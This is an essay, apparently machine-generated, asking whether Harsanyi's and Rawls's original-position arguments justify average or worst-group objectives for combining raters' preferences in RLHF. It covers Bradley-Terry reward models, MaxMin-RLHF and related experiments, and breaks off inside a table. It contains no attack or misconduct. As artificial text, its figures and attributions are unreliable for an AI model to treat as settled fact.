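# Does original-position reasoning apply to aggregating raters' preferences in AI training?

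## The two thought experiments and how preference training works

Companies that build AI language models ask people to compare the models' answers, and they train the models on those comparisons. People often disagree about which answer is better, so a developer who wants one model for everyone needs a rule for combining conflicting judgments. Some researchers have looked for one in political philosophy, using the original position, a thought experiment in which people choose shared rules without knowing what place they will have under them. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls each developed a version of it to think about how to arrange a society. It is an open question whether the reasoning still holds when people are choosing a formula for training a model, and the answer may differ for the two versions.

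*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) discusses Rawls's thought experiment as a way to find principles for AI that people with different values could accept. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a technical paper on training with mixed preferences, presents a theorem of Harsanyi's as background for adding up users' utilities. Other researchers train a model to do as well as possible by whichever group it serves worst, an approach that readers tend to associate with Rawls.

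### Harsanyi's chooser and Rawls's parties

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, started from the difference between personal and moral preferences. A wealthy capitalist who favours capitalism because they expect to be a minor official under socialism has a personal preference. They would be making a moral judgment if they chose between the two systems without knowing what position they would have in either.

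Harsanyi made this exact with two stipulations. In a society of n people, the chooser has the same probability, 1/n, of taking the place of each member, from the best-off to the worst-off. Harsanyi called this the equiprobability assumption. The chooser also maximises expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible place by its probability, adding up the results and taking the option with the highest total. With equal probabilities the total is

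(1/n) × (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ),

and that is simply the average utility of the society's members. Harsanyi's chooser therefore picks the arrangement with the highest average, a conclusion for which Harsanyi had also given formal proofs in the 1950s.

Harsanyi's chooser takes on other people's tastes along with their circumstances. In his example, a fair judge of a fish-heavy diet for students in a dormitory asks whether the students like fish and ignores the judge's own liking for it. The chooser therefore needs to know a great deal, including what everyone wants and how badly they want it. The chooser lacks only the knowledge of which person the chooser will turn out to be.

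Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, called the limit on the choosers' knowledge a veil of ignorance, and named a 1953 paper by Harsanyi as the closest earlier statement of the idea. But Rawls's veil hides much more than Harsanyi's. The people behind it, whom Rawls calls the parties, do not know their class, their talents, their values or even their attitude to risk. They do not know how rich their society is or which generation they belong to, but they keep their general knowledge of economics, politics and psychology. They also have no probabilities for the positions they might occupy. Harsanyi reports that Rawls objected to using probabilities in the original position without empirical evidence, and the parties have no evidence about which position is likely to be theirs.

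The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry calls the utilitarian veil thin and Rawls's thick, and gives a reason to prefer the thick one. Unjust institutions can create unjust desires, such as racial prejudice, and a chooser behind the thin veil gives these the same weight as everyone's other existing desires.

People who do not know what they value cannot rank societies by how well each would satisfy them. Rawls therefore has the parties pursue primary goods, which citizens need whatever their aims. These are rights, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect (roughly, the features of institutions that let people feel respected and feel that their plans are worth pursuing). Each party prefers more of these goods to less. The parties feel no envy, and behind the veil they take no interest in helping one another.

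Harsanyi and Rawls also differ on what people are choosing. Harsanyi applied the test to any social arrangement, from a whole economic system down to a single practice. Rawls's parties choose principles for the basic structure, which is a society's main political, economic and family institutions, taken as one system. Rawls (1999) started there because these institutions shape what people can expect from life from the beginning, and nobody deserves their starting place. A position here is a place in society, such as that of an unskilled worker, and applying the principles means comparing the life prospects of a representative person in each position. Rawls warned that the same principles might not work for private associations. He also excluded the case of someone dividing goods among needy people known to the giver.

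Rawls argued that the parties would agree on two principles. *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)* reproduces their final wording. The first gives each person the same claim to a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties, compatible with the same liberties for everyone. The second requires that social and economic inequalities attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and that they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, a requirement called the difference principle. The liberties have priority, so a society may not trade them for economic gains. One of Rawls's arguments for the principles uses the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best.

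This agreement is hypothetical. Rawls meant it as a way to work out what people's own convictions about justice commit them to. Within the thought experiment, though, the parties settle the terms of their society for good, and they know that every citizen will know those terms.

### From raters' choices to a trained model

The usual way to train a model on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. The developer trains a language model that can follow instructions, then collects preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally optimises the language model against the reward model. Developers now combine RLHF with training on example answers and on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Preference training mostly covers what no program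 can check, such as style, where people also have the most room to disagree.

Preference training uses a set of comparisons. The developer takes a prompt, has a model write two outputs, y and z, and shows both to a rater, a person whose judgments of model outputs go into training. The rater picks the better one, and the developer records the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected output. Some developers ask for a rating on a scale, which would show how strong the preference is, but Lambert notes that the most common practice is to keep only which output the rater preferred.

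The developer then fits the reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an output into a single score, r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y preferred to z) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the records. Adding 100 to every score would leave every predicted choice the same, because only the gaps between scores enter the formula, so a score of 7 has no meaning on its own.

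In the last step the developer trains the language model, at this stage called the policy, to write outputs that score well. A reward model is only a stand-in for people's judgments, and a policy that chased the score without limit could drift far from the kind of text the raters had judged. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

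KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for its outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The developer sets β, and a larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when β is large, even a small gap in score can shift a lot of probability from one output to another.

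Disagreement between raters and uncertainty within each rater can produce the same fitted scores. Suppose that 80% of raters always prefer y to z, and the other 20% always prefer z. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1.39, because sigmoid(1.39) is about 0.8. The gap is the same if every rater is unsure and picks y 80% of the time.

The policy step can then increase the majority's advantage. If the starting model produced the two outputs equally often, the best policy at β = 1 produces y four times as often as z. At β = 3 it produces y 64 times as often, so the raters who wanted z hardly ever get it.

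Halpern and colleagues conclude that when raters really disagree, fitting a reward model is a form of preference aggregation as well as statistical estimation. They find that with unlimited comparisons, and with each output free to take any score, the fitted scores rank outputs by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers the output to a randomly drawn rival. A developer who pools everyone's comparisons has in effect adopted something close to an old voting rule, perhaps without meaning to.

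Raters supply the comparisons. Users live with the trained model and may never have rated anything. Developers decide whom to hire as raters, which prompts to show them, how to combine their choices and how large to make β. Halpern and colleagues describe the step from raters to users as one of three leaps a reward model has to make, along with those to new prompts and new outputs. The leap to users can fail, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when contractors do not represent the public, a model trained on their pooled labels follows an implicit aggregation rule and the result is not society's preferences.

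### Models P and Q

A developer can keep raters' preferences separate before combining them by an explicit rule. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes one method that does this, MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2024. They assume that raters fall into groups and that each group's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with its own parameters. The developer can then measure how well a trained model serves each group by the group reward, which is the average score that a reward model fitted to that group gives to the trained model's outputs.

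Suppose group A makes up 80% of a population and group B the other 20%. The developer can release one of two models, P or Q, and everyone will use it. The numbers are invented, and we assume for now that a point means the same thing in both groups.

| | Group A (80%) | Group B (20%) | Weighted average | Lowest group reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Model Q | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6 |

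The average objective maximises the population-weighted mean of the group rewards. Model P scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 and model Q scores 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.8, so the average objective picks P. The worst-group objective, also called maximin or egalitarian training, maximises the lowest group reward. It picks Q, whose lowest group reward is 6, over P, whose lowest is 2.

Moving from P to Q takes 3 points from each member of group A and gives 4 to each member of group B. Group A is four times as large, so among 100 people it loses 240 points in total while group B gains 80. The average objective would favour Q only if group B made up more than three-sevenths of the population (about 43%). Group size makes no difference to the worst-group objective, which would favour Q even if group B were one person in a thousand.

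Harsanyi's chooser would have an 80% chance of landing in group A and, if the group rewards measure utility, would take P. A chooser following the maximin rule would take Q. It is less clear what Rawls's parties would do with the table, because they would not know the 80% figure and do not judge options by how well they satisfy preferences.

### Where raters differ from citizens

Five differences between preference training and the choice of a society's institutions could each weaken the analogy.

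A single output usually decides very little. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports a simulation of an everyday disagreement, in which 60 artificial raters made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. One group of 20 preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another wanted detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the last liked technical, formal answers of 40 to 60 words. A user who gets an answer of the wrong length loses a few seconds, whereas the basic structure of society affects a person's chances in life. Some disagreements about outputs matter much more than length, though, and small losses may add up over thousands of conversations.

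Developers can also learn who their raters are by recording which rater made which choice, asking raters about their background, or grouping them by their answers. Rawls's parties cannot favour themselves because they do not know which place in society is theirs, whereas a developer with this information who wants to reason from behind a veil must choose to disregard it. Rawls's principles also may not apply here, since he did not mean them to govern how someone shares out particular goods among identified people.

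Raters supply preferences, which are among the things that Rawls's veil hides. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes the preferences that a training method elicits from people's preferences about their own welfare and their preferences about what is good overall. The three can differ. A rater who marks an output as toxic is judging the output, and that judgment is only distantly related to how well anyone's life is going. A high group reward may therefore be a poor guide to utility in Harsanyi's sense, and it does not measure primary goods.

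It is also doubtful whether a developer can compare the scores of different groups. The average objective requires unit comparability, the ability to tell whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. The worst-group objective requires level comparability, the ability to tell whether one person is worse off than another. The example with P and Q assumes both. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so one cannot conclude from a score of 2 for group B and 10 for group A alone that group B is doing worse. Harsanyi believed that people can make rough comparisons by imagining themselves with someone else's circumstances and tastes, but fitting a reward model does not involve this exercise.

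Finally, nobody in preference training enters a binding agreement. Rawls's parties commit to principles that will govern their society, and they have to consider whether they could still support those principles after learning their place in it. Raters agree to do a task and may never find out how the developer combined their answers. Users agree to even less, and if they dislike the model they can often switch to another, which is far easier than leaving their society.

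## The case for the average: any user could be anyone

The simplest reason to release model P is that a randomly chosen user can expect 8.4 points from it, compared with 6.8 from model Q. Harsanyi gave two arguments that would make this higher average a moral reason to choose P. The equiprobability argument starts from someone with an equal chance of being each member of society. The aggregation theorem uses no veil of ignorance and starts from conditions on how individuals and society rank risky options. Both use the theory of choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018) describes Harsanyi's two early papers as departing from the prevailing approach, since most welfare economists of the time left risk out of their analysis.

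### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi first published the equiprobability argument in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) and returned to it repeatedly. *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) reprints a 1977 essay in which he allowed the chooser to be an interested outsider instead of a member of the society, and compared this outsider to Adam Smith's impartial and sympathetic spectator. A developer choosing between P and Q is in a similar position.

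Rawls objected that the parties have no evidence for any probabilities. Harsanyi answered that the equal chances can also express the moral principle of giving everyone's interests the same weight at the outset. A developer may not need that answer, because it can get evidence by counting users. If 80 users in every 100 belong to group A, a randomly chosen user has an 80% chance of being in group A. The developer does have to sample people rather than conversations, because otherwise someone who sends 500 messages a day would count a hundred times as much as someone who sends five.

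*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) includes a separate premise that the chooser must adopt other people's tastes, so someone who imagines being Ann must rank the options as Ann would. The chooser must still judge how much a gain on Ann's scale matters compared with a gain on Bob's. Between P and Q, P has the higher average unless a point in group B matters more than three times as much as a point in group A.

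The argument is most attractive when people are in the majority on some questions and in the minority on others. A shared model settles many disagreements, and someone in the majority about length may be in the minority about tone. Suppose a developer faces 100 disagreements with the same numbers as P and Q, and each user has an independent 20% chance of being in the minority on each. If the developer always picks the option like P, a user would have to be in the minority at least 43 times to do worse. The chance of that is below one in 100,000, so almost everyone gains from the average objective, including people who lose on particular questions. But people who are in the minority every time, as speakers of a minority dialect might be, lose every time.

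### A sum without a veil

Harsanyi (1955) added the aggregation theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The theorem is about lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have given probabilities.

We can measure utility with lotteries. Suppose a user likes a detailed answer best, a short answer less and a wrong answer least. We give the detailed answer a utility of 1 and the wrong answer a utility of 0. We then ask the user what chance of getting the detailed answer, with the wrong answer otherwise, would be as good as getting the short answer for certain. If the user says 70%, the short answer has a utility of 0.7. Economists call these numbers von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Choosing a different zero or unit would change the numbers but not the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

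The method works if the user's preferences satisfy four axioms, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** rankings carry over, so if X is no worse than Y, and Y is no worse than Z, then X is no worse than Z.
- **Independence:** if one lottery is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both does not change which is better.
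- **Continuity:** if one lottery is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some mixture of the first and third is better than the second, and some other mixture of them is worse.

Harsanyi assumed that each individual's preferences satisfy axioms of this kind, and that the moral preferences of whoever judges for society do too. He added a Pareto condition. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, a lottery that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone then it is better overall. It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

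W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, with every weight above zero.

It may seem surprising that addition comes out of premises that do not mention it. A simplified version of Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's two-person proof shows how this happens. Let W(a, b) be the social utility of an outcome that gives Ann utility a and Bob utility b, and set W(0, 0) to 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

- The first toss leads to (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails.
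- The second toss leads to (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails.

Ann has a 50% chance of a in both tosses, and Bob has a 50% chance of b in both. Neither of them has a reason to prefer one toss, so by the Pareto condition the tosses are equally good for society. Their expected social utilities must then be equal:

½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b), and so W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

So social welfare W is the sum of a part for Ann and a part for Bob. When lotteries affect only Ann, the Pareto condition also requires society to rank them as she does. Two expected-utility scales for the same ranking can differ only in their zero and their unit, so Ann's part must be a fixed multiple of her utility. The same is true for Bob, so W(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b.

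Harsanyi added a fourth premise, that society treats individuals symmetrically, to make the weights equal. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the theorem by itself supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, because each person's utility scale has its own arbitrary unit. A developer who gave groups A and B half the total weight each would score P at 6 and Q at 6.5, and would therefore release Q while satisfying all of Harsanyi's premises except symmetry. To get from the theorem to P, the developer has to count people equally and measure their utilities on a common scale.

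The proof also uses outcomes that benefit Ann and leave Bob with nothing, and a developer who releases one model to everyone may be unable to produce them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk don't think this is a problem, since ethical theory can consider merely possible cases. A developer can at least imagine giving each group its own model.

### What raters' choices leave out

*The Sign Estimator* calls the population's average utility a canonical measure of social welfare and cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify using it. But it acknowledges in a footnote that its utilities are over deterministic outcomes, whereas the theorem is about lotteries. The difference matters because a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility depends on what risks someone would take to get an outcome, while a Bradley-Terry score depends on how consistently raters choose one output over another. A rater might pick British over American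 spelling every time and hardly care which one a model uses.

Each user of a language model does face a lottery, because the model samples its outputs. *The Sign Estimator* accordingly treats a trained model as a probability distribution over answers. But in the usual procedure, raters compare two answers rather than say which of two distributions they would prefer to face.

Suppose a medical question has a correct answer, a vague answer and a dangerous answer, and raters choose correct over vague 73% of the time and vague over dangerous 73% of the time. The fitted scores are then about 2, 1 and 0. A model that gives the correct answer half the time and the dangerous answer half the time has the same average score as a model that is always vague. Most patients would surely take the vague model. The developer can't learn this from the comparisons, and has assumed that users are indifferent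 between the two models. To find out, the developer could describe both models to users, including how often each goes wrong, and ask which they would rather use.

The Pareto condition also becomes less convincing when the preferences come from raters. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes but not over matters of fact. If every rater prefers a confident answer because they all wrongly believe it is true, their agreement is a poor reason to train a model to give that answer. Harsanyi would have corrected preferences for factual error before counting them.

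Even if we accept Bradley-Terry scores as utilities, ordinary training does not maximise their average. *The Sign Estimator* gives an example with two types of user. Suppose an answer is 1 point better than the alternative for 70% of users and 4 points worse for the other 30%. The average difference is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so maximising the average would mean rejecting the answer. In pairwise choices, the first type picks it about 73% of the time and the second about 2% of the time. It therefore wins about 52% of all choices, and a reward model fitted to the pooled data scores it above the alternative. If the minority's loss rose from 4 points to 100, the answer would still win about 51% of choices, because users can at most reject it every time.

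*The Sign Estimator* proposes a different fitting method, which picks the scores that agree with the most observed choices. It recovers the ranking by average utility if individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In an experiment, a language model imitated 200 survey respondents and judged 43,834 pairs of answers. The new method cut disagreement with the true average ranking from 12% of pairs to 8%, though the "true" utilities also came from choice probabilities rather than lotteries. The method would also fail in the two-type example, where the spread is lopsided and most choices favour the answer with the lower average utility. *The Sign Estimator* cites earlier work showing that no method can recover the average in general.

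Harsanyi also endorsed a theorem that involves no risk, which Marcus Fleming had proved in 1952. Its main premise is that when two outcomes differ only for two people, how everyone else fares doesn't affect which outcome is better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how to build utilities from this premise by finding gains for one person that are morally worth exactly as much as a given gain for another. The theorem would avoid the problem with lotteries, but someone would have to judge how one person's gains compare with another's, which raters don't do when they compare two outputs.

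### Does the sum measure welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark argue that Harsanyi's sum might not be a sum of welfare, even with perfect information about lotteries, because von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities may not be the only way to measure how well things go for someone. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces this objection to a 1976 paper by Sen and reports that philosophers now call it the standard objection to Harsanyi.

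Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate it with a utility that equals the square root of welfare, as it might for a cautious person. Two people with 5 units of welfare each have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, their total utility is about 3.2, although their total welfare is still 10. Adding utilities then gives extra weight to people who are badly off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, a rival to utilitarianism.

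If we treat the scores of P and Q as welfare and take square roots as utility, P still ranks higher, 2.81 to 2.61. With a more risk-averse utility function, such as minus one divided by welfare, Q ranks higher, −0.15 to −0.18. So the theorem doesn't determine which model is better unless we specify how utility depends on welfare.

Harsanyi thought the objection misread what the utilities measure. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must care at least a thousand times as much about winning as about losing the $5. On this view, the risks people are willing to take are evidence of what matters to them. Harsanyi argued that someone who risked a great deal for a university education has shown how much they want one, and that society should take this into account.

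Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it would mean for one gain in welfare to be twice as large as another. She compares this to asking whether one cube is twice as big as another, which could refer to side length, face area or volume. If "welfare" was indeterminate in this way, Harsanyi was proposing one reasonable way to make the word precise, not confusing utility with some other quantity that everyone already understood.

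This seems a good defense of Harsanyi, but it does not help a developer much. Greaves finds the lottery-based measure plausible partly because it comes from people's rankings of risky prospects, which gives it some connection to how much a change matters. A Bradley-Terry score has no such connection.

The theorem is still informative for those who side with Sen. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that it links attitudes toward inequality with attitudes toward risk. Suppose you think it is bad for a person to stake all their welfare on a double-or-nothing bet at even odds. If you accept the theorem's premises and count everyone equally, you must also think it is worse for one person to have everything and another nothing than for both to have half.

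### Tossing a coin between groups

The economist Peter Diamond objected to one of Harsanyi's premises in a short 1967 comment. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to something they cannot share, so giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob. Diamond argued that tossing a coin could be better than either, because it gives both a fair chance. The independence axiom of expected-utility theory rules this out, since it makes any lottery between two equally good outcomes exactly as good as they are. Greaves notes that critics have questioned the expected-utility axioms especially for rankings of what is better overall, so one could accept independence for a person's own choices and reject it for society's.

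A language model can randomize in the same way. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, A wants answer y, and B wants answer z. Each user gets 1 point from the answer they want and 0 from the other.

| | Group A | Group B | Average | Lowest group reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always z | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| y or z with equal chances | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average objective gives all three models the same score. The worst-group objective gives the highest score to the one that randomises, because a group reward is an average over the model's outputs. Anyone who defends the worst-group objective in this form therefore agrees with Diamond and has to reject the independence axiom.

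A common reply to Diamond is that having had a fair chance is part of what happens to a person. If Bob minds that nobody considered his claim, losing without a coin toss is a worse outcome for him than losing after one, and his utility should reflect this. The average can then be higher with the coin toss, without violating any of the axioms. But one could defend the axioms against almost any counterexample by redescribing the outcomes.

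Language models allow a better reply, because a model samples a new answer for each conversation. Ann and Bob toss their coin once, and afterwards one of them has nothing. Someone who puts 200 such questions to a model that randomises will get the answer they want about 100 times. Everyone therefore gets a similar share of good answers, which is more than an equal chance. If the first few good answers help a user more than later ones do, the average objective will favour randomising, as long as the developer measures utility over a user's whole experience with the model. So one can accept much of the appeal of Diamond's coin here and keep independence.

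Randomising lowers the average reward more when the groups are unequal. With 80% of users in group A, always answering y gives an average reward of 0.8. Answering y 80% of the time and z 20% of the time gives an average of 0.68, raising group B's reward from 0 to 0.2 and lowering group A's from 1 to 0.8. Ordinary training can produce this mixture, as in the earlier example with β = 1, but as a side effect of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Raising β weakens the penalty, and the share of conversations in which group B gets its answer then shrinks towards zero. If the model can find out which answer a user wants, giving that answer is better for both groups than randomising.

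### What a developer can still take from Harsanyi

Harsanyi's arguments support the average objective if the developer has measured users' utilities by asking them about risks and has put all the groups on one scale. Without those measurements, averaging group rewards may be a sensible convention, but Harsanyi's theorem does not justify it.

Other parts of Harsanyi's view require less. If each user has the same chance of being drawn, the developer should weight groups by their share of users, not their share of raters, who may be quite different people. The developer can also apply the Pareto condition knowing only how each group ranks whole models. If every group, properly informed, would rather use one model than another, there is a strong case against releasing the one they like less. The condition can't settle the choice between P and Q, because group A prefers P and group B prefers Q.

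## The case for the worst-off group, and why it is not Rawls's difference principle

Group B would be better off with model Q, but the average objective gives the group weight only in proportion to its size. Ordinary training can give it even less. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites seven papers on undesirable properties of RLHF, such as giving minority groups too little weight. One response is to keep training the model for whichever group it currently serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to do this, and most later work on the problem starts from it.

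### What one reward model does to a minority

Chakraborty and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes, then tested how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

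The egalitarian case is strongest here. People in the minority use the same product as everyone else and may pay the same price for it, but the model serves them badly because there are few of them. If they are in the minority on most questions, they can't expect to make up the loss on the others. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* treats this as a fault in the procedure. It argues that the way a developer builds the training objective should not put any group at a systematic disadvantage, and that fixes after release only address the symptoms.

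Some misfit is unavoidable with one reward model. Suppose group A, with 80% of the raters, picks y over z 90% of the time, while group B picks y 20% of the time. The best single reward model predicts the pooled rate, which is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. This is 14 percentage points away from group A's rate and 56 away from group B's. Chakraborty and colleagues proved a general version. For any group,

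distance between the pooled reward model and the group's own ≥ ε × (1 − the group's share) / 4D.

The distance is between the parameters of the two reward models. The term ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups, it is the gap between their choice probabilities, here 0.7. D is an upper limit on the size of the numbers the reward model uses to represent an output. A further theorem uses this result to derive the minimum loss of reward for the group, compared with a model trained for that group alone. It is larger for small and distinctive groups, and smaller when the developer heavily penalizes drift from the starting model.

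What Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result does not favour the worst-group objective over the average objective. When groups disagree, no shared model can give each group what its own model would, and the worst-group objective also produces a shared model. The theorem is a good reason to fit separate reward models, but a developer who has done so can still maximise their weighted average.

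### Training on the lowest group reward

If the developer does not already know which group each rater belongs to, MaxMin-RLHF first sorts the raters into groups. The developer starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that makes that rater's recorded choices most probable. Each reward model is then refitted on the comparisons made by the raters assigned to it, and the two steps are repeated until the assignments stop changing. This is a form of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard way to fit a model when the groups in the data are unknown.

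The developer then trains the language model in rounds. In each round, the developer calculates every group's reward and updates the model to raise the lowest one, with the usual penalty for drift. If group A's reward is 10 and group B's is 2, the update aims only to raise group B's reward. If group A's reward later falls below group B's, the updates switch to group A.

In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. A majority group supplied 80% of the comparisons and preferred positive reviews, while a minority group supplied the other 20% and preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model produced reviews that were very positive but longer than the minority wanted. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

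These two groups hardly disagreed. The majority was nearly indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so a short positive review suited everyone. Averaging accurate group rewards should have led to the same kind of review. The experiment is therefore evidence against pooling the comparisons, but it offers little evidence about a real conflict like the one between P and Q.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of simulated groups. The sorting step put every user in the right group after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won. The ratios are of majority to minority users in the data for the single reward model.

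| | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward model, 1:1 | Single reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, majority | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Pair 1, minority | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Pair 2, majority | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Pair 2, minority | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Pair 3, majority | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Pair 3, minority | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

The minority does 10 to 15 points better under MaxMin-RLHF than under a single reward model trained on 10:1 data. But MaxMin-RLHF learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison, and there the minority does 8, 2 and 3 points better. The minority does better in all three pairs, but with 50 prompts the standard error of each figure is about 7 points, so most of the individual differences could be chance. The majority also did slightly better under MaxMin-RLHF in every pair, so here too the method did not have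 to trade one group's reward for the other's.

### When the worst-served group is small

The worst-group objective does not depend on a group's size, but the developer still has to learn what the group wants, and a small group supplies few comparisons. When *SharedRep-RLHF* repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities, the minority's results got worse, and MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority of about 20% to bring the two groups near parity.

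*SharedRep-RLHF* proposes learning part of the reward model from all raters' comparisons. This shared layer represents traits such as correctness or brevity, and each group has its own weights on those traits. The majority's comparisons therefore help the developer estimate what the minority wants.

The largest improvement came on school mathematics problems. The majority mostly wanted short answers, the minority mostly wanted step-by-step explanations, and both cared somewhat about correctness. The researchers compared each trained model with one trained on the true rewards. With a 5% minority, the shared method won 25.3% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences, and MaxMin-RLHF won 4.9%. The reported gain of "up to 20%" is this difference in percentage points.

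MaxMin-RLHF did better than the shared method once the minority reached 15%, winning 30.5% against 24.9%, and its lead was larger at 20%. It also did much better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which is hard to explain except by variation between training runs. On film reviews, the shared method led at every minority size, by 0.8 to 7.5 points. Sharing seems to help most when data from the minority is scarce. Collecting more comparisons from minority raters would address that scarcity more directly.

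A newer experiment suggests that always training on the lowest group reward may not be the best way to raise it. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) trained three small models to match the survey answers of people in different countries and of demographic groups in the United States. Their method gives extra weight to groups that lag behind but always includes the others. On the international questions, it produced a higher lowest score than training on the minimum for all three models. Srewa and colleagues point out that training on the minimum discards the training signal from the other groups' rewards and can stall once the worst group improves. On one of the US tests, training on the minimum produced a slightly higher lowest score, 0.294 against 0.285, but a lower average, 0.434 against 0.499.

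These are all research results. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that developers have not yet applied methods from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, to any broadly available model.

### How Rawls's name became attached to a formula

Chakraborty and colleagues take their objective from an egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which says that society should maximise the lowest individual utility. They cite Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* for this rule, and *SharedRep-RLHF* cites the same book for the same purpose. Chakraborty and colleagues do not mention Rawls in their argument or references. Sen did not follow Rawls on this point. Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, list the book's 1970 edition among works that criticise the difference principle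 when read as a maximin principle.

Other papers make the association with Rawls. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) reports that his framework has appeared in computer science through minimax fairness, mostly in work that tries to minimise a system's errors for the group it serves worst. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the name "Rawlsian maximin" for maximising the utility of the worst-off individual. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) says that someone who does not know which utility they will receive will rationally prefer the allocation with the better worst outcome. It calls this the difference principle and defines it with the maximin formula.

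Hibbard (2015) made an early proposal of this kind for AI in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book first posted in 2014. He imagined a very capable system that models every human being and asks each modelled person to rate possible futures from 0 to 1. He first had the system maximise the average rating. Then, under the heading of Rawls's theory of justice, he replaced the average with the minimum.

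Hibbard soon gave up the minimum. A system that helped only the least contented person seemed politically unrealistic, and someone whom nothing could satisfy would make the formula useless. Death caused a worse problem. If a dead person counts as a permanent 0, no action can raise the minimum, but if the system leaves out the dead, it can raise the minimum by letting the least satisfied person die. Hibbard also noted that the ratings are subjective rather than objective measures of well-being. His summary of Rawls had included equal liberties and open positions, but neither appears in the formula.

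### Three different things

The maximin rule, the worst-group objective and the difference principle all involve making the worst case as good as possible. They differ in what they rank and in what counts as the worst case.

| | What it ranks | The worst case | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin rule | Options open to a chooser who is uncertain how they will turn out | The option's worst outcome for the chooser | By whatever the chooser cares about |
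| Worst-group objective | Trained models | The group with the lowest reward | By scores from reward models |
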